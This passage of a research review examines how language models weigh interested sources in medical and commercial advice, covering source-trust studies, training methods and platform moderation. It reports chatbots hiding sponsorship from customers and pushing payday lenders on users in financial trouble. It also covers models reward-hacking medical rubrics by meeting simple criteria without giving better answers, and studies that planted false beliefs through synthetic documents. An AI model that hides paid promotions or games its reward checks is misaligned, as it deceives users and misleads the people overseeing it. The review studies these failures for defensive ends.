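Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces blanket scepticism. That fits Sonnet 4.5 and OLMo when they were asked to verify, since their reliance on sound evidence fell about as much as their reliance on fabricated evidence. It overstates the problem for Opus 4.5, whose reliance on impossible statistics fell almost five times as much as its reliance on valid ones. GPT-5.4 did about as well with the checklist. Both models still gave valid evidence somewhat less weight, which in medicine would include discounting some sound trials and legitimate minority views.

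### A very faint conflict of interest

The same experiment varied whether the thread disclosed a conflict of interest. Disclosure changed reliance on the analyst by 0.018 on average. Replacing a bare number with a sensible method and valid statistics changed reliance by 0.445, about 25 times as much.

These figures are weak evidence that models ignore conflicts of interest, because most of the disclosures were so mild that a human reader might have ignored them too. In one business thread, the analyst's disclosure was "Same model I built when I sourced them", which makes sense only to a reader who knows something about venture capital. One of the clearest disclosures was a remark that an advertising agency had used its results to pitch for double the fee. The public health threads didn't mention a financial interest. In one, the analyst's supposed conflict was having presented the model at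 a conference, which sounds more like a credential.

The published average also combines disclosures about three different sources. Relying slightly more on the analyst would be sensible if the disclosure concerned one of the analyst's opponents, but a mistake if it concerned the analyst.

One of the researchers read 100 of the models' reasoning traces, chosen at random, and found that three mentioned a conflict of interest, although about seven in eight threads contained at least one of the disclosures. The models evidently don't look for hints of this kind. The experiment didn't test how they would react to a plain statement such as "the manufacturer paid for this trial".

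### Official names, famous names and repetition

Models prefer some sources to others, but their preferences depend more on a source's status than on its stake in the claim. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the nationality of an invented person. They attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user, and measured how the attribution changed the probability of each answer. Overall, the models preferred government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual.

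Favouring institutional sources is a reasonable rule for a person's date of birth, but it gives little protection against sellers. The experiment had no category for companies with something to sell, and a seller can choose an official-sounding name. The models would probably give extra weight to the supplement trial because its funder, the imaginary "Healthy Memory Institute", sounds like an institution.

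Repetition could also reverse the ranking. When Schuster and colleagues repeated the information from the less credible source, models often switched to it, although repetition adds no new evidence. This gives some support to Crossman and colleagues' worry about sellers flooding the internet with copies of the same opinion. The test used an older generation of models and trivial facts that no model could have known beforehand. A current model judging a medical claim could also draw on its training.

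Most of the models also chose an answer more than half the time when they could have said that the question was unanswerable, even though they had no good basis for choosing.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, showed image-reading models the same news articles under the mastheads of eight real newspapers and broadcasters, and asked "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" For one small open model, changing only the name moved the probability of "yes" from about 1% for the *National Enquirer* to more than 99% for the *New York Times*. The model's ranking of the outlets roughly matched professional ratings, though it overrated the *Daily Mail*. A respected masthead also kept its high rating when the article contained warning signs of poor sourcing.

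This result is weaker than it looks because the question was about the source, not the article, so a model that answers based on the publication's name is doing more or less what the researchers asked. Liao and Cao also cite a text-only study of twelve models by Khan and colleagues, which bears more directly on the problem. In that study, the models' preferences for particular sources could outweigh the content and persisted despite explicit instructions to ignore them. Larger models had stronger preferences.

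For most patients, the alternative to a chatbot is a search engine, which has its own commercial slant. Tan and colleagues found that chatbots' answers were less commercially biased than web search results. A research synthesis cites this finding, but some of its authors work for a private health provider, so its emphasis on the finding should be discounted slightly. The finding is consistent with the other results, since a chatbot can be less biased than search results and still give sellers' claims too much weight.

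### How newer models judge evidence and motives

To discount a sponsored trial properly, a model first needs to judge how strong the trial would be if nobody had an interest in it. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, using Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which are much more recent than the models in the YouTube experiment. The models saw up to 16 related experimental results from cell biology and genetics and estimated the probability that a hypothesis was true, for example that a drug makes a certain gene less active in a type of cancer cell.

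Both models could rank hypotheses fairly well. Given one true and one false hypothesis, Opus 5 gave the true one a higher probability about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6-Sol about 74%. But their probabilities were generally too low, given that half of the hypotheses were true. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 or 0). Neither model did significantly better than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Telling the models to start from 50% improved the probabilities a little but made the ranking worse.

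The models also changed their probabilities by more than individual results justified. Such a model could discount a sponsored trial by the right amount and still believe it too much. The test didn't vary who had paid for the experiments, so it measures how models respond to results but not whether they discount interested sources. Most of the researchers work for Edison Scientific, which had trained a competing model for the comparison, though they have released their data and code for others to check.

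Newer models also seem charitable about people's motives. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used a story about a doctor who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. In most versions the doctor reports the colleague. People and models rated how far duty, concern for others, self-interest and a wish to harm the colleague explained the doctor's decision. When the doctor reported the colleague, four recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rated self-interest 0.10 to 1.46 points lower than people did on a six-point scale, and rated concern for others higher.

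People's ratings can't be treated as the correct answers, since the doctor is fictional and human readers may be too cynical. Reporting fraud is also very different from selling a supplement. But the experiment is still relevant to commercial claims, because the open model Gemma 4 rated self-interest much higher when Wu and Shi added a sentence saying that the two doctors were rivals for the same position. In a similar story about an insurance employee, Gemma suggested a wish to harm colleagues in 55% to 93% of its answers when the text mentioned a grudge, and almost never otherwise. People suggested it in 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers even when the text didn't mention a grudge.

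A model may therefore reason well about a stated motive and still not suspect an unstated one. The YouTube experiment also suggests this, because a reminder about incentives improved the models' judgments. Sellers rarely write that they need the sale, so a separate step to identify a page's owner and give the model that information might help more than a general instruction to be sceptical. None of these tests included such a step for a medical claim.

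### When the chatbot's operator is paid

In the cases discussed so far, the interested party is one of the model's sources. The operator can also be an interested party, if it earns money from a recommendation. The model then receives the sales message as an instruction, and the user, who should discount the model's advice, may not know about the payment.

This arrangement is becoming common. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google put advertisements in its AI search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025 and that OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) points out that people can scroll past a sponsored search result or install an ad blocker, because the advertisement is separate from the rest of the page. Neither defence works if the model includes the promotion in the text of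 its answer. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies servers that deliver advertisements to AI agents rather than to people.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on the YouTube experiment, gave 23 models the job of helping customers of a flight booking site. The operator's instructions suggested, but did not require, favouring certain airlines that paid the site a commission. Each customer could choose between a sponsored flight and one at little more than half the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. On average, the models recommended it more often to customers who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%).

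The stronger objection to a model following its operator's suggestion is that customers often didn't learn about the arrangement. Following the suggestion isn't necessarily wrong in itself, just as a shop assistant may recommend the shop's own brand. In a second test, the customer asked to book a particular flight, and the model could mention a sponsored alternative. Models that mentioned it failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models least likely to recommend the expensive flight, concealed the sponsorship nearly every time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices or flight times. The problem was what the text left out, as in the posts about medical tests that Nickel and colleagues studied.

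In the test closest to the case of a vulnerable patient, a user in serious financial difficulty asked for advice. The operator had told the model to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". That condition gave the model a good reason not to mention them. Claude Opus 4.5 left them out of almost all its answers, but the nine other models tested recommended them in at least 60% of theirs. A supplement shop could give its chatbot a similar instruction about customers who are worried about their memory.

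When instructed to put the customer first, most models recommended the sponsored flight less often, though many still recommended it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often than without the instruction, sometimes in over 90% of cases, even when told to consider only the customer's interests. An operator therefore has to test such an instruction on the model it uses.

### The replication and the table trick

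Maier and colleagues repeated these experiments on twelve models, only two of which had been in the original study, and found the same main pattern. The ten open models, some released in 2026, recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of cases on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. They promoted payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs. The software counted any mention of a lender as promotion, but a manual check of 30 answers suggested this made little difference.

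The exact percentages are much less reliable than the pattern. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of the new trials, compared with about 71% implied by the original results, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model in the meantime. Both studies also used a language model to classify answers, and the results depended on which one was used. When Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 answers to three judges, the sponsored rate was 47%, 65% or 71%. At one point, a setting that cut the judge's output short produced a rate of 4.7%. Figures from different studies are therefore a weak basis for comparing two models.

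The replication also tested what users can do for themselves, by adding one of four short requests to the customer's message:

| Request | Sponsored rate, ten open models | Sponsored rate, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
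| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The table request is impressive, but it combines a call for neutrality with an instruction to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, which in this experiment was always the unsponsored one. The experimenters had also given the model accurate prices for both flights. A patient has no such simple rule for choosing between two drugs, and the model's information about the drugs may come partly from their manufacturers.

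The request to disregard sponsors is easier to transfer to medicine, since it doesn't tell the model which option to choose. It lowered the sponsored rate in every model, but the user has to suspect sponsorship before asking.

Labelled advertisements still swayed the models in the closest medical test, the drug-advertising experiment that Shryock reported. The harm is harder to judge than with the flights, because no single figure like a ticket price showed that one drug was clearly worse. Doctors read such answers too. Crossman and colleagues point out that models already summarise evidence and draft letters in ophthalmology, where a slight preference for one company's drug could affect many patients without any of them seeing an advertisement.

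A patient or doctor could still ask for a similar table that lists all the reasonable treatments side by side, with their benefits, harms and the funding of the main trials. This would at least make a missing alternative or an unmentioned side effect easier to spot. Maier and colleagues tried the table only on flights, so it is unknown whether it would also remove a sponsor's influence from the model's final recommendation.

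## Methods for training models to weigh medical sources

Some of the instructions that Pradhan and Goley tested made models doubt sound evidence about as much as fabricated evidence. Training might work better, because developers can reward a model for telling the two apart. They can add information about sources during pretraining or fine-tuning, through the rewards used in reinforcement learning, or in the documents that a retrieval system supplies. Researchers have tested the reinforcement learning approach on medical questions. The main experiments on the other approaches used trivia, news, online shopping and invented facts, so they suggest what might work on medical sellers' claims but don't show that it does.

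### Filtering or labelling the training text

The crudest approach is to remove sellers' pages before training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tested a general quality filter on a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Keeping only the 70% of documents that a classifier rated highest raised the average score on ten general benchmarks from 55.7 to 56.0. The gain was small, probably because the same classifier had already filtered the collection once.

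That filter wasn't designed to catch commercial medical claims, and one that caught them would also remove useful material, because companies publish much of the information about their own drugs, including side effects. A model that had never been trained on a stem cell clinic's sales page might also be worse at recognising one in a prompt.

Labelling keeps these pages but marks where they came from. Gao and colleagues put each document's web address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of it for the first 90% of training. The model was trained to predict the document's words but not the address. For the last 10%, they left out the addresses so that the model would also work without them. After training on 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the model scored 56.7, the same as a model trained conventionally on 240 billion.

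That is a large saving, but the model may not have been learning whom to trust. When the researchers replaced every address with a random string, the score stayed at 56.7. The labels seem to help by showing which documents belong together. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also found that addresses sped up training, but that labels giving each page's quality score made no noticeable difference. Printing a DISCERN score at the top of every health page might therefore achieve little, although these experiments measured general performance rather than how much weight a model gives a particular claim.

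A source's name can affect a model's answers even after training. Gao and colleagues' model answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com, and 53.6% when it began with the address of the message board 4chan. Invented addresses also affected its accuracy, so a seller might benefit from registering one that sounds like a medical journal.

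Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, came closer to testing trust. They gave famous people aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and trained a model on statements of who each alias stood for, along with questions and answers about the person. Each statement began with one of two random strings used as tags. Statements with the reliable tag always matched the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did. The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, without any questions to show which were right. Afterwards, the model was more likely to answer as if a new statement were true when it carried the reliable tag, although nobody had explained what the tags meant.

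In one variation, the tags were sometimes wrong. When they were right only half the time, the model ignored them and relied on whether a statement fitted the rest of the data. When they were right 95% of the time, it relied more on statements tagged as reliable that contradicted the data than on statements tagged as unreliable that fitted it. A model could come to treat "funded by industry" like the "unreliable" tag if nearly all the industry-funded trials in its training data were bad.

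The effects were small, and the data were artificial. In one test, the model relied more on statements with a new tag than on those with the reliable one, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

Adding "this is an advertisement" to a page in the training data may not stop a model from learning the page's medical claims, because commercial medical claims are usually plausible and warnings may have little effect on plausible claims. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on synthetic documents that presented false facts as true. Some of the documents began with a disclaimer stating that their purpose was to make a model believe something false. The disclaimers weakened belief in egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on plausible ones, even though the models easily recognised the documents as untrustworthy when asked directly.

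Training a model to trust labeled text can also make it accept false claims that carry the label. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) examines models trained to accept whatever appears inside a special tag in the prompt. When the tag contained a false fact, they still held to it after two rebuttals in 47% to 55% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. The training also seems to have affected how they processed text outside the tag. A measure of how strongly a model's internal activity registers a statement as false fell from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34. If developers created a "verified source" tag for health pages, they would have to strictly control who could use it.

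### Fine-tuning on documents with credibility labels

Credibility labels in a prompt help only if the model uses them, and older models often made little use of them. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried to teach models to use such labels in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*. They took existing sets of questions and used a retriever, a program that scores how well a text matches a question, to label documents and sentences as having high, medium or low credibility. They gave GPT-3.5 each question with the labelled documents and the correct answer, and had it write an explanation that took the labels into account. They then fine-tuned small open models to produce these explanations without being given the correct answer.

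One of their tests mixed real news with fake articles written by language models. When three quarters of the articles were fake, an ordinary Mistral model with seven billion parameters answered 32% of the questions correctly, even with the labels, while a fine-tuned version answered 61% correctly. The labels in this test were unusually good because the researchers knew which articles were fake. On three other datasets, replacing the retriever's labels with correct ones raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned Llama model by 14 percentage points on average. A medical version would therefore depend heavily on how accurately someone traced the funders.

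None of the tests was specifically medical. The training data included PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, but it's unclear how much of it the models saw, because the counts for the separate datasets add up to about 27,000 examples, while the paper gives a total of about 15,000.

The training labels also measured relevance, which has little to do with whether a source has a stake in the claim. For the tests, Pan and colleagues rated relevance, age and, where it applied, the source's reliability, and used the lowest rating as the label. In medicine, this rule could give the same "low" to an irrelevant page about sunscreen and to a careful company trial of the drug in question. A single label for a whole document also can't separate a manufacturer's admission that its own trial found no benefit, which deserves extra weight, from the advertising around it, which deserves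 very little.

Fine-tuning can also make a model resist correction too often. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several replies at each turn. They scored each reply by how many correct answers it led to, and trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. Some models learned only from cases where they should resist a wrong argument, some only from cases where they should accept a correction, and some from a balanced mix. The table shows the results for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

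| Training | Kept a correct answer when challenged | Accepted a correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Resistance only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Acceptance only | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training for resistance alone left the model almost unable to accept a correction, and it didn't even make it better at keeping correct answers on this test. Some of the resistance-only models had learned to refuse to answer questions. A health model trained only on misleading sales pages could fail similarly.

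Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that a smaller model given the balanced training decided whether to change its mind mainly by comparing how probable it already considered the two answers. Those two probabilities alone predicted its decision 96% of the time. This works for trivia questions, where the model has usually seen the right answer before. But a new treatment or a legitimate minority view starts with a low probability, so the model would be less likely to accept it even if the argument for it was good.

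### Rewards from medical rubrics

In reinforcement learning with a rubric, a model writes several answers to a question, and another model checks each one against a list of criteria worth points. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, uses doctor-written rubrics in which some criteria add points and others subtract them. Developers can use the same format for training.

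DISCERN's questions are easy to turn into rubric lines, but a model can learn to satisfy the simplest lines without giving better answers. The invented lines below are for a question about the imaginary memory supplement, whose only trial came from an institute run by one of the seller's directors.

| Topic | Simple line | What a model could fake | Stricter line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources (DISCERN 4) | +3 for citing a source | An invented or irrelevant reference | +3 if the cited trial exists and found what the answer reports |
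| Balance (DISCERN 6) | +3 for mentioning other options | The same list of options in every answer | +3 for comparing the supplement's evidence with that for a named alternative |
| Uncertainty (DISCERN 8) | +3 for mentioning uncertainty | "More research is needed" | +3 for explaining that late registration leaves the trial's original aim in doubt |
| Funding (not in DISCERN) | +3 for mentioning funding | A warning about industry money in every answer | +3 for identifying the institute's link to the seller |

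HealthBench scores an answer by dividing its points by the total positive points available. Suppose a developer uses the four simple lines and subtracts 6 points if the answer repeats the unsupported claim that the supplement stops memory loss. An answer that satisfies all four lines but repeats the claim scores (12 − 6) / 12, or 50%. An answer that only says "there is no good evidence that this works" scores 0, so training on this rubric would favour the misleading answer.

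Reward hacking occurs when a model's score rises but its answers don't improve to match. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied this in a seven-billion-parameter model, including versions trained on medical questions. In the study's own rubrics, about 90% of the lines rewarded answers for including something and 9% for leaving something out. The same patterns were weaker on HealthBench, where the shares were 76% and 22.5%. More lines about what an answer should leave out may therefore help, though the two sets of rubrics could also differ in other ways.

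Such lines can also add points that an answer hasn't earned. For its analysis, the study counted every avoided penalty as a success, which raised all the HealthBench scores because the model seldom incurred the penalties. In the supplement example, this scoring would raise the short honest answer from 0 to 6/18, or 33%, but it would give the same score to an answer that never mentioned the supplement.

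*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) suggests "protocol-level" rubrics, and *Eat Your Precision* (2026) suggests a training objective based on precision. The results of any rubric depend on the model that applies it, and a grader as lenient as Gemini was with the immunotherapy videos would reward a lot of faking.

A rubric for handling claims from interested parties also needs to penalize dismissing a sound trial just because a company paid for it. Otherwise, warning about industry money can only raise the model's score, and training gives it no incentive to warn selectively.

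### Ranking and labelling sources before the model reads them

A retrieval system can use information about sources without changing the model, by putting better sources first, removing the worst or attaching labels. Pan and colleagues tried all three with GPT-3.5 on their fake news test. When three quarters of the articles were fake, GPT-3.5 answered 23% of the questions correctly without help, 41% with labels and 43% with the articles reordered. Removing low-rated articles raised the figure only to 29%, perhaps because the ratings were imprecise and the system also removed some real news.

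The researchers argue that keeping every document and training the model to use the labels is better than removing low-rated documents. On the fake news test, the advantage was small. Their fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter Llama model answered 44% of the questions correctly, while a version trained on the same material without labels reached 41% after the low-rated articles were removed. The gap was much larger on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, at 51% against 35%.

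For health questions, reordering sources seems safer than removing them. A clinic's page is a poor source on whether its treatment works but probably the best source on what it charges, so the right order depends on the question.

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate check on advice in *Under the Influence*. They gave six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, 24 tasks of three kinds: finding a safe download among websites with viruses, choosing the best online listing while avoiding a scam, and picking the code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 acted as an adviser that had the right answer and instructions either to help or to mislead. The table shows the average share of tasks the models solved.

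| Adviser | No protection | Warning in the prompt | Bayesian check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misleading | 30.6% | 48.7% | 66.9% |
| Helpful | 91.1% | 75.5% | 73.9% |

Being good at a task didn't protect a model from bad advice. Opus 4.8 solved 75% of the download tasks alone and none with a misleading adviser, although there were only four. When asked, the models could usually tell good advice from bad. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the actions recommended by misleading advisers at −0.47 on average and those recommended by helpful ones at 0.54. But they often failed to use this ability while doing the task, as with the impossible statistics in Pradhan and Goley's experiment.

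The researchers' check, which they call a vigilance harness, makes the model use it. One call to the model reads the advice and extracts the recommended action. A separate call rates that action without seeing the adviser's argument, and a third chooses an action without knowing about the advice. The harness keeps an estimate λ of how useful the adviser is, starting at 0.5. If the rating is *v*, the probability that the adviser is helpful becomes:

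P = λ(1 + v) / (λ(1 + v) + (1 − λ)(1 − v))

The harness then moves λ part of the way towards P:

new λ = λ + 0.5 × |v| × (P − λ)

If the adviser's choice differs from the model's, the harness uses the adviser's choice only when λ is higher than τ, an estimate of how often the model solves such tasks alone.

Helpful advice lost most of its value because the harness often ignored good advice on the first decision, and the shopping and coding tasks involved only one decision each. For example, suppose τ is 0.7 and the model rates the first piece of advice at 0.54. P is then 0.77, and λ rises to only 0.57, so the harness ignores the advice. The harness would follow advice on a first decision only if the model rated it at about 0.9 or higher.

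Lowering the threshold τ helps the harness use good advice but weakens its protection against bad advice. When Robinson and colleagues set τ to 0.5, the harness followed any first advice with a positive rating. The models solved 57% of the shopping and coding tasks with a misleading adviser and 97% with a helpful one. With τ set to each model's estimated ability, the figures were 65% and 78%. The better setting depends on how common bad advice is, which varies between medical topics.

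A medical version could extract the claim from a clinic's page and check it against independent evidence before considering the clinic's arguments. Robinson and colleagues didn't test this or train any of the models. Their harness also doesn't account for who pays the adviser. It rates advisers only by the model's assessment of their advice, so it can wrongly penalize those with unpopular views. A model given only the official advice from 2000 would have poorly rated an allergist who recommended feeding peanut to infants early. The harness would then have given that allergist's advice less weight on the next question too.

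Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skepticism*, try to go further than general distrust by prompting a model to work out a language teacher's aims and incentives. They report that these prompts brought a model's judgements closer to a rational standard, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4o under ordinary prompts. The comparison is hard to trust because their figures for ten ordinary models match, after rounding, those that Wu and colleagues published for recommendations about finance, real estate and medicine. Chen and colleagues describe different materials, and two separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce the same results for all ten models.

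Their scoring is also strange for work that aims for more than scepticism. A model counts as more vigilant if it changes its translation less after a teacher deliberately corrects it, so a model that ignored good corrections would score well.

### A matched training set for one claim

A model can learn to distrust a funder automatically if that funder's name nearly always appears with bad evidence. A developer can prevent this by varying the funder and the quality of the evidence separately. Kesselheim and colleagues used this design to study how doctors react to trials, and it could also produce training data. The example below is a proposal with invented figures.

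Each training text summarises a trial in which researchers reported that a supplement improved memory in people over 65. Either the manufacturer or a public research agency paid for the trial. In the strong version, the researchers registered their plan in advance, compared the supplement with a placebo in 1,200 people and reported every planned outcome. In the weak version, they registered their plan after the trial had ended, tested 40 people and reported one of nine outcomes. The rest of the text is the same in every version.

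The reader starts with a 30% belief that the supplement works, as in the earlier drug example, and Bayes' theorem gives a target for each cell. The third column shows the chance of a positive result if the supplement works and the chance if it doesn't.

| Funder | Evidence | Chance of a positive result | Target belief | Desired answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public agency | Strong | 0.80 / 0.05 | 87% | The supplement probably improves memory. |
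| Manufacturer | Strong | 0.90 / 0.10 | 79% | The supplement probably improves memory, but an independent trial should confirm it because the manufacturer paid for this one. |
| Public agency | Weak | 0.60 / 0.30 | 46% | The result is promising, but the trial is too small and leaves out too much to rely on. |
| Manufacturer | Weak | 0.88 / 0.80 | 32% | This trial says very little, because the manufacturer could have picked the one good result out of nine. The supplement may still work. |

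The manufacturer's funding lowers belief by 8 percentage points when the evidence is strong and by 14 when it is weak. In the weak trial, this removes almost all of the increase the result would otherwise justify. Belief never falls below the original 30%.

Now suppose a developer collects only the two most obvious kinds of example, strong public trials and weak company trials. Let F be 1 if the manufacturer paid and 0 otherwise, and let W be 1 if the evidence is weak and 0 otherwise. The following rule fits both kinds of example perfectly for any value of *a* between 0 and 1:

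belief = 87 − 55 × (aF + (1 − a)W)

The data can't show which value of *a* is right, because F and W are always equal. If *a* is 1, the model uses only the funder. It gives the manufacturer's strong trial 32%, which is 47 points too low, and the public agency's weak trial 87%, which is 41 points too high. This is blanket distrust of companies and blanket trust in public agencies, and nothing in the training would correct it. A model may well learn this rule, because the funder appears in a single phrase, while judging the trial requires comparing dates, numbers and outcomes. Training on funder labels alone is worse, because it fixes *a* at 1 from the start.

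With all four cells, only a rule that uses both facts fits:

belief = 87 − 8F − 41W − 6FW

The training targets have to differ between funders. If the developer rewarded only correct guesses about whether a treatment worked, and made the same share of each funder's treatments work, the funder's name would carry no information. The model would then learn to ignore the name, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model ignored tags that were right half the time.

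The developer could fine-tune the model on the desired answers, or use reinforcement learning with a penalty equal to the squared distance from the target. For the manufacturer's strong trial, a model that treats all companies as unreliable and gives 32% would receive a penalty of 0.47², or about 0.22. A model that ignores the funder and gives 87% would receive a penalty of only about 0.006. Even on the weak trial, the penalty for ignoring the funder would be 0.02. The penalties for ignoring the funder are so small that the model might never learn the discount, so the developer may also need to reward the right difference between the model's answers for the two members of each pair.

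One claim is also too few, since the model could memorise four answers about one supplement. A useful set would cover hundreds of claims and many funders, including trials in which a manufacturer reports that its own product failed. The developer would keep some claims out of training to test whether the skill carries over to them.

The targets are the hardest part to get right. A developer could estimate them from older trials by counting how often later independent trials confirmed a positive result in each of the four cells. That should be feasible for common drugs, but probably not for most supplements, because few ever get an independent trial.

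## Telling legitimate minority views from commercial claims

A detector that flags stem cell clinics and supplement shops will probably also flag some dissenting doctors, because their pages can look much the same. Both groups contradict medical guidelines and tend to cite few studies, sellers because good ones don't exist and dissenters because nobody has done them yet. They also often publish on small sites and complain that the medical establishment ignores them.

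To tell a legitimate minority view from a commercial claim, a system has to find out who gains if readers believe it, and whether the author gives reasons and data that others can check. Some cases will still be hard to classify. For example, a doctor may sincerely believe in a treatment that colleagues reject, and sell it because nobody else will provide it.

### Four cases

In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid, stress and lifestyle. *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* describes how gastroenterologists and surgeons argued about which drugs and operations best reduced acid. Two Australians, the pathologist Robin Warren and the physician Barry Marshall, proposed that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, caused ulcers. According to The Independent's *Nobel for scientist who poisoned himself to prove his ulcer theory*, Warren said it took others a decade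 to accept this. The Nobel Assembly (2005) awarded them the prize in medicine for the discovery. Its citation, quoted in the Mail & Guardian, attributes more than 90% of duodenal ulcers and up to 80% of gastric ulcers to the bacterium.

The main commercial interest was on the majority's side. Acid-reducing drugs controlled ulcers without curing them, so many patients kept taking them, and by the late 1980s one of these drugs, Zantac, was the world's best-selling medicine. Marshall and Warren's view was legitimate well before anyone knew it was right, because they had described the bacterium and grown it in a laboratory, and other hospitals could try to do the same. But people remember this case because the dissenters won. Many ideas in medicine are rejected for good reason, so a model shouldn't treat rejection as a sign that an idea is right.

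The claim that opioids rarely cause addiction suited the companies selling them, and it became mainstream. In 1980, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick reported in a five-sentence letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* that they had found only four well-documented cases of new addiction among 11,882 hospital patients who had received an opioid. Their data didn't cover people who take opioids at home for months. In 2017, Pamela Leung and colleagues found that 72% of 608 later citations used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare, and 81% didn't mention that the patients had been in hospital. Purdue Pharma, which launched the opioid OxyContin in 1996, paid specialists to speak and gave money to pain societies while its sales staff played down the risk. In 2007, an affiliated company pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about how addictive the drug was. For much of that time, doctors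 who warned about addiction were going against common advice.

Andrew Wakefield's claim about vaccines was unpopular, and he had a financial interest in it. In 1998, he and 12 colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* on 12 children with bowel and developmental problems, and he publicly suggested that the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine might be linked to autism. In 2004, the journalist Brian Deer revealed that Wakefield had been receiving money through a lawyer who was preparing a case against the vaccine's makers. Wakefield hadn't disclosed this in the paper, so no detector could have found the interest from the text. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010. A Danish study of more than 650,000 children later found no increase in autism among vaccinated children.

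Homeopathy treats patients with remedies so diluted that they often contain none of the original substance. Few doctors accept it, and its practitioners and remedy makers earn money from it. In 2015, Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council reviewed the research and found no reliable evidence that it worked for any condition.

| Claim | Support among doctors at the time | Who gained from belief in it | Evidence |
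|---|---|---|---|
| A bacterium causes most ulcers (1980s) | Low | Few; makers of acid-reducing drugs gained from the older view | Checkable, later confirmed |
| Opioids rarely addict pain patients (1990s) | High | Opioid makers | Weak |
| The MMR vaccine may cause autism (1998) | Low | Wakefield, through undisclosed litigation money | Weak, later refuted |
| Homeopathic remedies work | Low | Practitioners and remedy makers | Trials, but no reliable benefit |

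A detector that judged claims by popularity would have flagged Marshall and Warren and passed the opioid claim. A minority view can also lose its legitimacy over time. In 1998, it was reasonable to ask whether a vaccine could contribute to autism, and researchers tested the idea. Someone who makes the same claim today without addressing those results no longer holds a legitimate minority view.

Trusting only established publishers doesn't solve the problem either. Zielinski (2023), in *Health On the Net Foundation 'permanently discontinued' (7)*, argues that only its source can guarantee that health information is good, and proposes that the World Health Organization run a trusted web domain. He doesn't think this would hold back science, since researchers could still challenge the best available information. That is plausible, but a trusted domain that included *The Lancet* would have carried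 both Marshall and Warren's early findings and, later, Wakefield's paper.

### What happened when platforms policed medical claims

Social media companies have made both errors on a large scale. The best-documented wrongful warning involves *The BMJ*, a British medical journal. On 2 November 2021, it published an investigation into Ventavia, a company that ran some of the trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. A former employee, Brook Jackson, had supplied dozens of internal documents, and the article raised concerns about data integrity and patient safety. *Viral Suppression* reports that the article received more than 3.5 million hits.

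Eight days later, readers began to have trouble sharing it on Facebook. Coombes and Davies (2022) report in *Facebook versus the BMJ* that some couldn't post it at all, while others saw a warning that it was "missing context" and could mislead people. The warning linked to an article by Lead Stories, a fact-checking company that Facebook paid. Lead Stories had not identified any factual error, but its article's web address contained "hoax-alert". The BMJ's editors called the fact check "inaccurate, incompetent and irresponsible" in *Editors ask Mark Zuckerberg to correct errors*.

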